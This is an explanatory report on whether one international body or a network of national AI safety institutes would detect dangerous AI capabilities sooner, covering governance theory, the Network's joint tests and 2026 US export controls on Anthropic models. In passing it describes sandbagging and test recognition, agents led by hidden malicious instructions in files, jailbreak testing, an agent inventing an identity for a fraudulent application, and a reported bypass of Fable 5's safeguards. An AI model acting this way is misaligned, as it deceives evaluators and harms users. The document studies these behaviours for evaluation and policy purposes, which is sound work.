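# One international body or many national ones: which would catch dangerous AI capabilities sooner?

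## What it means to catch a dangerous capability, and how regimes differ

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and operating a computer, so even its developer cannot list in advance everything it will be able to do. Some of these abilities, called dangerous capabilities, could cause severe harm. Examples include carrying out serious cyberattacks, helping someone make a weapon and escaping the developer's control. Governments want to discover dangerous capabilities early enough to act before they cause harm. Partly for this reason, several have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that evaluate advanced models.

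Few governments can catch dangerous AI capabilities alone. A company may train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others, and the harm may occur in a country with no authority over the training or the sale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review to which over 100 experts contributed, reproduces a count showing that 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Every other government depends heavily on foreign regulators or on the goodwill of foreign companies. One remedy would be a single international body with its own power to examine models. Another is a set of national authorities that share what they find. Which would catch a dangerous capability sooner depends first on what catching one involves.

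### How testers find a capability, and how they miss one

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Testers who worry about cyberattacks might give a model real software and count the security flaws it finds. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in the software. In red-teaming, people or an automated system act as attackers, searching for inputs that bring out the model's worst behaviour and changing tactics as they go. Red teams can find problems that no fixed test would reveal, but they need expertise and often special access to the model.

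Tests seldom give a clear yes or no on whether a model has a dangerous capability. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. An authority therefore has to decide how much suspicion counts as a finding, and two careful authorities may set different thresholds.

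Weak testing methods are one reason a capability goes unnoticed. A multiple-choice test can reward shortcuts and so give a score that has little to do with the skill being tested. Some models perform worse under test than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often. Red-teaming results can change with the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low.

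Lack of access is a separate problem that better tests don't solve. Developers know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how the model scored on internal evaluations. They keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Pre-release access is permission for an outside tester to examine a model before the public or customers can use it. Without it, an authority can't start examining the model until it is released.

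Even that day may come late, because leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, and their staff may use a model for weeks or months before any outsider sees it. A model can also gain abilities after its initial training, through further refinement or because users let it spend more computing power on each answer. Some rules single out models for scrutiny if the computing power used to train them exceeds a threshold, and a model that improves in these other ways can stay below it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, leave the least room for late discovery, because no one can recall the copies.

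### From danger to action

Four events lead from a danger to its remedy: the danger arises, someone detects it, others receive notice, and someone acts. An invented example gives their timing in days.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A developer finishes training a model that can break into hardened company networks |
| 42 | Testers at a national authority discover what the model can do |
| 49 | The authority tells its counterparts abroad and the companies most at risk |
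| 63 | The developer blocks the capability for every user |

Detection latency is the time from when a danger exists to when some authority knows of it, here 42 days. Notification latency is the time from when one authority or company knows to when the others who need to know are told, here 7 days. Response latency is the time from notification to an action that reduces the danger, here 14 days. The world was exposed for 42 + 7 + 14 = 63 days. If the testers had worked twice as fast, the total would have fallen by three weeks, to 42 days. That reduction would hardly have mattered if the developer had then spent half a year disputing the finding.

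If the developer's own engineers had noticed the capability on day 12 and told nobody, detection latency would still be 42 days, since no authority would have known any sooner. But notification latency would run from day 12 to day 49, and the two intervals would overlap for 30 days, during which the engineers knew about the capability and the authorities did not. More testers might shorten that delay by finding the capability independently, while a duty to report would address its cause, the engineers' silence.

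Day 0 is much harder to determine in a real case than in an invented one, because investigators usually have to work backwards from the discovery. If the capability grew gradually, there may be no single day to find. Real detection latencies are therefore estimates, and often lower bounds.

These figures describe only the models that somebody can examine. Coverage is the share of relevant models, developers and places that a regime can reach. If ten developers could have trained the model in the table and the authority has access to six, the timeline holds only for those six. At the other four, the capability goes undetected until an accident, an attack or a leak reveals it. A regime can therefore report fast detection by testing only the developers who cooperate, so a comparison of speeds means little unless it also gives each regime's coverage.

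### One centre, several centres, or no order

In international relations, a regime is the set of principles, rules and procedures that states come to expect one another to follow on an issue. In a centralised regime, one international body has authority over the issue. In a polycentric regime, several independent authorities take account of one another and share information. In a fragmented regime, several authorities work on the same issue with little or no coordination. A polycentric regime and a fragmented one can have identical organisation charts, so telling them apart requires checking whether a finding in one country changes what officials do in another.

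One international body and many national ones are points on a scale of centralisation. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, place world trade, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), near the centralised end and environmental agreements much further towards the decentralised end. Parts of a single regime can also differ in how centralised they are. For example, national authorities might agree on a common set of tests and have a shared office maintain them, while each keeps the power to ban a model in its own country.

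The idea of polycentric government grew out of an argument about American cities. Municipal reformers saw overlapping cities, counties and districts as chaos and wanted to merge them. In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, replied that many formally independent centres of decision could work as an orderly system, and that overlap alone did not prove waste. In *Polycentricity*, Ostrom (1972) restated the conditions for such a system to perform efficiently: the units must match the scale of the effects they deal with, cooperate when it benefits them all, and have a further way to settle their conflicts. He also admitted that the earlier article had not fully accounted for the general system of rules within which independent units adjust to one another, or for the need to enforce those rules.

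Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, tested the idea in the field. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared police departments across American metropolitan areas and found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. For crime laboratories and radio communication, however, having only a few providers was associated with greater efficiency. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (2009), Ostrom extended the argument to climate policy. She argued that a policy adopted only at world level is unlikely to win enough trust from citizens and firms, and that naming a single governing unit tempts each member to rely on the others' efforts. Smaller units can experiment and compare results, provided that information networks and monitoring link them.

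Dangerous AI capabilities do not fit this theory neatly. A model that can break into networks can do so anywhere, so no national authority matches the scale of the harm, and Vincent Ostrom's first condition is not met. But a laboratory needs only the model and skilled staff to test for such capabilities, not worldwide jurisdiction. The best size of organization for finding a danger may therefore differ from the best size for acting on it, just as the best size differs for police patrols and crime laboratories.

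The usual term for arrangements between states is "regime complex". *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) describes a continuum from a fully integrated institution with hierarchical rules to a scatter of institutions with no core and hardly any links. A regime complex lies in between, as a loosely coupled set of narrower regimes with no overall design. Their example is climate policy, which includes a UN convention, ozone treaty, World Bank funds, clubs of large economies and bilateral deals. Keohane and Victor expect a comprehensive regime only where the most powerful actors want much the same thing. Elsewhere a complex is more likely, and its advantages are that different states can accept different obligations and its parts can change at different speeds.

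Keohane and Victor concede that an ideal comprehensive regime would probably do better, but they object to comparing a real complex with an ideal that politics will not allow. The integrated regimes that states do manage to build are monopolies, which are hard to repair. For example, one scheme under the Kyoto Protocol gave credits for cutting emissions in developing countries. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits represented no real cut, yet the UN process struggled to fix the problem. Complexes go wrong in other ways, through conflicting rules, extra veto points and governments that shop for the softest forum. Keohane and Victor propose judging a complex by its coherence, accountability, effectiveness, determinacy (whether the rules are clear), sustainability and epistemic quality (roughly, whether the rules fit the science and can change with it). These criteria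 leave out speed, which is reasonable for a problem that builds up over decades but a serious omission where the damage could come within days.

### What centralising gains and costs

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examine whether one body or many should govern AI. They weigh six considerations, drawing on the record of trade, environmental and security regimes.

One argument for centralisation is political power, since a strong single body can stand up to rival organisations and its own members. Without one, contradictions between policies persist. For decades the ozone treaty encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, although they are potent greenhouse gases, and no body had the authority over both problems to correct this. The WTO, by contrast, has such influence that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures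 for fear of conflicting with its rules.

A single body would also cost less to run than several, and it would be easier for poorer states and civil society groups to take part in, since they cannot send people to every meeting. Cihon and colleagues add that separate bodies must each hire from the same small pool of machine-learning experts. That argument is, if anything, stronger for dangerous-capability testing, which also needs specialists in weapons or hacking.

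Slowness and brittleness count against centralisation. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs; the round that opened in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to reach 38%. The time states take to write rules is a reason to doubt that a new agency would arrive in time, but it doesn't indicate how quickly a standing agency would notice a dangerous model. Once it exists, a central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and it may fail to adapt when the problem changes. The paper suggests that brittleness depends largely on design, and mentions periodic renegotiation and expiry clauses as remedies.

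Another argument against a central body is that strict obligations keep states out, while wide membership tends to weaken the obligations. Negotiators kept the legal duties in the 2015 Paris climate agreement light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. The problem is worse in AI than in most fields because so much depends on a few countries. An inspectorate with real powers but with neither the United States nor China as a member would miss most of the models it was built to examine.

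Forum shopping, the practice of moving an issue to whichever body suits, can help or harm. Campaigners frustrated by slow talks on landmines moved to a new forum and won a ban. Rich states used the same tactic to move intellectual property rules between organisations until they reached the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether forum shopping would do more good or harm in AI.

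A central body gives states one place to coordinate policy and agree on common rules. Separate bodies sometimes converge on their own, as the tariff agreements of the last century did when they came together in the WTO, but that took decades.

The paper concludes that how well a central body is designed matters more than whether governance is centralised. A well-designed body with a coherent remit could be beneficial, but a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because an ineffective institution can survive and block better attempts. The paper also expects fragmentation to persist for now, and advises monitoring whether the various bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill the gaps. *Fragmentation and the Future*, the later journal version, keeps both the conclusion about design and the advice on monitoring.

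Their forecast has held. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, finds the international response to AI still fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding, and cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important initiatives while about a hundred had joined none. Chesterman also stresses that private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, a point often lost in the debate over structure. Creating an international agency or a network of national ones does not in itself give them access to firms' models.

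*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) goes further and calls global coordination with uniform standards and binding enforcement unrealistic given current mistrust. It proposes a polycentric approach that begins with domestic schemes, bilateral agreements and groups of laboratories. Part of its reasoning is that states and firms have an incentive to hide strategically important capabilities. That is a good argument against expecting a strong treaty soon, but a weaker one for a network, which depends on what its members choose to share.

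### Four questions for any regime

The same four questions apply to an AI regulator, a disease-surveillance system, an export-control group and a nuclear inspectorate.

A description of a regime's coverage has to include the models, sites or countries it cannot reach, and whether it may examine models before release or only afterwards.

In judging how quickly an authority detects a dangerous capability, the source of the discovery matters as much as the number of days it took. A discovery is evidence about the authority's methods only if it came from the authority's own tests rather than, say, a newspaper.

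Response time includes both the time to warn the right office and the time to act on the warning. If a warning arrives in an hour but waits a month for a signature, the response has taken a month.

A formal veto may block a central body from acting. For years the UN climate convention had no agreed voting procedure, because adopting one required unanimity and oil-exporting states refused. In a network of national bodies, one reluctant member usually cannot stop another from acting at home. But a developer can still decline to hand over its model, and a government that finds a dangerous capability can keep it secret.

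## The network of AI safety institutes and its joint tests

The main standing arrangement among national testers is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through a public body that works on AI testing, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the Trump administration kept the institute's testing work but turned it more towards the commercial potential of AI. The center's parent agency, the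 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now uses the initials CAISSI for it.

The Network grew out of a summit in Seoul, at which the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* on 21 May 2024. The statement, published by the UK government, declared a "shared ambition" to develop a network and said that steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate", monitoring harms and incidents, and creating evaluations together. Germany and Italy signed but did not become founding members. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, the American secretaries of state and commerce announced in September 2024 that Kenya would fill the last place. China attended the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, but is not a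 member of the Network, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted. The Network therefore has no member in the country that produced almost a quarter of 2024's notable models.

The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Their *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the institutes as technical organisations and commits them to share research findings, results from domestic evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate". That phrase lets each member decide what to share, so a member could withhold an alarming test result without breaching the commitment.

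### Three joint exercises

The Network's most concrete work has been a series of joint tests.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests | First results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks: school mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual test in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore | 20 November 2024 |
| Languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts, covering ten languages with English; two hacking benchmarks, for Mistral Large only | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia; UK for hacking | February 2025 |
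| Agents | Two anonymised models for data leakage and fraud; two for hacking | 156 leakage and fraud tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking | 17 July 2025 |

The institutes ran the pilot to learn how to test together, so they included two benchmarks on which they knew strong models already scored near the top. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on the school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question. The American team measured 96.4% accuracy, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The teams then compared code and transcripts and found that their programs extracted answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning.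 After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The gap in reading comprehension scores came from how the teams chose to prompt the model, not from a bug. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions and recorded scores of 73.3 and 77.5. The American team had the same model reason step by step, spent longer refining the prompt, and recorded 82.7. If the test had measured hacking, with a danger threshold of 80, only the American institute would have raised an alarm.

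Singapore and Japan led the language exercise, which examined safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests. The Network released a short summary at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and a full report in June. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the same exercise, not a further round of testing. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages and had another language model grade the answers. Speakers of each language at the member institutes then graded them by hand.

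The human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of them gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. The automatic grader disagreed with the human ones on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, most often because it missed harmful help that followed a warning.

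Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests in their own computing environments to see whether the environment affected the results. The UK led a strand on hacking. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in English and Korean, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. This time the institutes agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which saved them much of the reconciling they had done after the pilot.

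Two decisions limited how outsiders could use the findings. Vij and colleagues do not disclose which model did worse. The Paris summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), warns readers not to take the results as a sign that any system is "unsafe or appropriate for release".

The exercise on agents came closest to testing dangerous capabilities. An agent is a model that plans, uses tools and carries out tasks with little supervision. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in full. In the part on data leakage and fraud, some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests. Some of these led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction, while others could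 cause harm if the agent was careless, for example if it posted a password along with some tweets. The testers wrote simulated tools so that the agent's actions could have no effect in the real world.

One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%, far below the rates for conversation in the previous exercise. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent could fail some tasks by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of attempts at benign tasks failed. There were now two automatic graders, and they did worse than before. They disagreed with humans in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and they classed an order to move money out of stolen accounts as benign. Some agents seemed to recognise that they were in a simulation. One made up an identity for a social security application while advising that such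 exercises be used responsibly.

For the hacking part, AISI, Australia and the EU AI Office (the European Commission's body for general-purpose AI) ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference, but results varied when a model repeated the same task. On 57% of the Intercode tasks, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. For the second model, the figure was 49%. A tester who allowed only one attempt could easily have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

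Faulty test environments also led to underestimates of the models' capabilities. UK AISI's summary of the work, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the models ran into such faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. It also reports that Model F was less accurate at higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, whereas Seah and colleagues report this for Model E. The United States is not listed as a participant in this exercise, though the testers used an American implementation of Cybench.

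The Network's pilot ran between October and 20 November 2024, so testing, debugging and publication took at most about seven weeks. The later reports do not give test dates. The summary of the language exercise came out 12 weeks after the pilot, and the agent results came out 22 weeks after that, when the Network met in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). All three releases coincided with international meetings, so their timing probably depended more on the diplomatic calendar than on the difficulty of the tests. Publication dates are also a poor guide to how fast members warn one another, because participants saw results as they came in. In the pilot, the technical teams met every week.

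### From safety to measurement

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and adopted the current name. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) noted that the new name drops the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of evaluation to keep up with the technology. The UK became the Network's coordinator.

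American politics may also explain the Network's narrower mandate, although no member has said so. The US institute had no part in the Paris summit of February 2025, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and a few months later it was renamed CAISI, without the word "safety". When the Network published its first points of agreement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government with those aims can work on measurement with one that worries mainly about catastrophe. If the narrower mandate helped to keep the United States in the Network, it was valuable, since most frontier developers are American.

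UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement, all sensible and general. They include that testers should state their objective, publish enough for others to repeat the work, and report uncertainty. Five questions remained open 15 months after the Network was formed. One was what information to share and what to withhold, which an alarm system would have to settle at the outset.

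The Canadian institute later proposed that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as successful jailbreaks and test data on weapons or hacking, according to a summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is good advice on publishing, but whether governments should share those details with one another privately is a separate question, and it matters more for catching a dangerous model.

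At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the Network (NAAIMES) presented its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is a manual for the third-party evaluators that businesses and governments rely on, and it covers tests that software can grade. It explains how to define what to measure, choose a benchmark, write the code, and check the results for errors.

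Much of the manual addresses failures that the joint exercises exposed. A long passage covers elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. The manual advises testers to do this on one part of the questions and keep a separate part, typically 20% to 30%, for the final score, so that they do not tune the model to the questions that will measure it. It also advises them to run each item several times, record whether the model's safeguards were on, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised a test. An institute that followed this advice would be less likely to miss a capability.

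The manual's exclusions matter more for dangerous capabilities. It does not cover red-teaming, expert assessment of specialised skills, how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. It also omits how to build new tests and interpret results, and it leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other publications. An institute would need several of these methods to establish that a model could break into a hardened network or guide a novice towards a weapon. The Network plans to focus on agents next, but it took 20 months to produce guidance on the simplest kind of test.

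### The Network as an alarm system

Governments hope the joint tests will warn them of dangerous capabilities. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says the exercises should help it manage the risks of AI "before they cause harm". Suppose one member of the network finds that a new model can break into well-defended company networks.

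The Network's founding texts and published guidance do not oblige that member to tell the others. They set no deadline for a warning and no emergency procedure for the members that receive one. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that an incident in one region, such as a security breach in a widely used AI system, could set off failures around the world. The countries most exposed might have no institute of their own and no seat in the Network.

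The members also might not agree that the finding was an emergency. At the Seoul summit, governments and companies promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* described the Paris summit of February 2025 as the deadline, but the Network's exercises and manual contain no such thresholds. Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo, in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, had advised members to seek consensus on some safety practices, above all on safety frameworks, which are developers' plans for handling dangerous capabilities. The Network chose to start with measurement instead.

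Access is a harder problem because the Network's members cannot solve it by agreement among themselves. The named models in its exercises were all open-weight, and none of the reports mentions a test of an unreleased model. Early access depends on what each institute can arrange with developers and their governments. Adding institutes does not improve coverage of a model that only its developer can examine. When AISI lost access to American models in 2026, its membership in the Network gave it no right to them.

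Staff at these institutes know one another and have debugged one another's code, so they could still share a warning by phone. An informal call might be faster than any treaty procedure, but a confidentiality agreement with a developer or a government's wish for secrecy could prevent it. Outsiders cannot measure how long such calls take or count the ones that were never made.

The Network's methods are polycentric rather than fragmented, because one member's findings change what the others do. Singapore corrected its mathematics score after comparing notes with the British and Americans. The organisers of the agent exercise hid the automatic grades from human graders because participants in the language exercise had asked for this. But there is no comparable public example of one member acting on another's finding about a dangerous model.

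The best defence of the Network is that its members need common methods before they adopt a binding threshold or a duty to notify. A warning is useful only if the recipients believe it, and in the pilot three competent institutes could not at first agree on how well a public model did school mathematics. If one of them had announced a dangerous capability, the developer could have pointed to the others' lower scores. This is a strong argument for delaying a binding threshold, since a few points might decide whether a company can sell its product. It is a much weaker argument for delaying a duty to notify, because an institute can report an uncertain finding, describe its method and ask others to repeat the test, which is how the pilot teams found their errors.

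Another defence of the network is that models have to be safe in many places and languages, and no single team of testers knows them all well. Vij and colleagues offer good evidence for this. English-speaking testers relying on an automatic grader would have misjudged many of the Japanese and Telugu answers. The Canadian team found that a test prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was useless in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. A central laboratory could hire speakers of all these languages, but it would struggle to match the local knowledge of institutes that work in them every day.

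That advantage is greater for safeguards than for capabilities. Software that breaks into a network works the same way whatever language the user requested it in, so one well-equipped laboratory could discover that a model can write it. But testing whether the model will give that software to someone who asks in Korean requires testers who speak Korean.

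## American control over who may test and use new models, June to October 2026

Because most frontier developers are American, the US government can decide which foreigners get their models. It did so twice in 2026. In June it barred all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, then lifted the ban after 18 days. In September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK's AISI until American agencies had tested them. It reversed that request 17 days after the press revealed it.

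### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. The company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and limited Mythos 5, which has fewer, to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest models for defending computer systems. By then, the programme included about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

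| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order tells US agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for examining new models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 10 June | A well-known figure claims on X to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time and disables both models worldwide |
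| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the restrictions on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) called the order the first export control to target specific AI models.

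The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed to the claim made on X two days before the order.

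Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gave Congress a different account in July. According to S&P Global (2026), a member asked him whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that CAISI, the US testing centre, was responsible for assessing them. The government has not published any such evaluation. It therefore remains uncertain whether its own testers found the problem or a company told them about it, and only the first would be evidence that official testing works.

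### The legal basis

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had never before sent one that applied to every foreigner in the world.

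Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers that the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

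The department took two new steps in treating a model as a controlled item and the use of that model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter named the models themselves and not any particular output, and the department could in principle have classified the models on its list of controlled items instead.

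The order was quick to issue for the same reasons that it was legally doubtful. An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter needs no formal sign-off from them, and that this one had no interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

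### Was there a danger to catch?

Anthropic disputed that the bypass revealed anything dangerous. It tested other models on the same work, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the safeguards work. Fable 5 relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block harmful requests. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, to be more certain of stopping the harmful ones. A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore get help only with routine defensive work that was blocked as a precaution. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be far more serious, but nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

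Anthropic and its partners have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the June bypass would score close to zero on the first criterion. Governments had no agreed scale when the Commerce Department acted. Anthropic argued that the department's standard, applied to the whole industry, would halt nearly all new releases.

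Anthropic had an interest in calling the finding minor. But it named the models it had tested, so others could check the comparison, and it says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. On the published evidence, the order looks more like an overreaction to a small flaw than a response to the discovery of a dangerous capability. A government may still be right to stop a model for a few days while it investigates a report like Amazon's. Keeping the order in force for 18 days is harder to justify, as is including Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to chosen partners.

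The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the US government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It agreed to provide staff to help with the tests and to report significant jailbreaks promptly. These promises do not cover foreign testers.

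### How allies replied

The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that the episode showed the danger of relying too much on certain models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported his remark and a similar one from Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission, who wanted Europe to avoid "risky dependencies" on one company or country. The Commission began assessing the effects on European users and, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026), cautioned Washington against discriminatory controls. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) recounts that politicians as politically far apart as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for European control over AI.

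One proposal, reported by Fortune (2026), was for the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. The article also quoted Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, who said Europeans had long known they depended on American technology but had "never really felt" it. Such a consortium might one day train its own models, but it would do little to help test American ones, because computing power does not give testers access to somebody else's model.

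Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, rejected the popular description of the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The shutdown supports his view, because Americans lost the models too. The way the department relaxed the order on 26 June supports it less well. It did so for American institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*), while Glasswing partners abroad, who were also defending computer networks, had to wait.

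The administration put similar pressure on OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that OpenAI would begin with a limited rollout of the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

### AISI loses its place in the queue

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, though American testing organisations received it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. The British government's first public reply was mild. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the Cabinet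 Office as saying that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with developers, including Anthropic.

The explanation came out on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports two reasons given by a senior official: the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The official also called this the policy for "every new frontier model".

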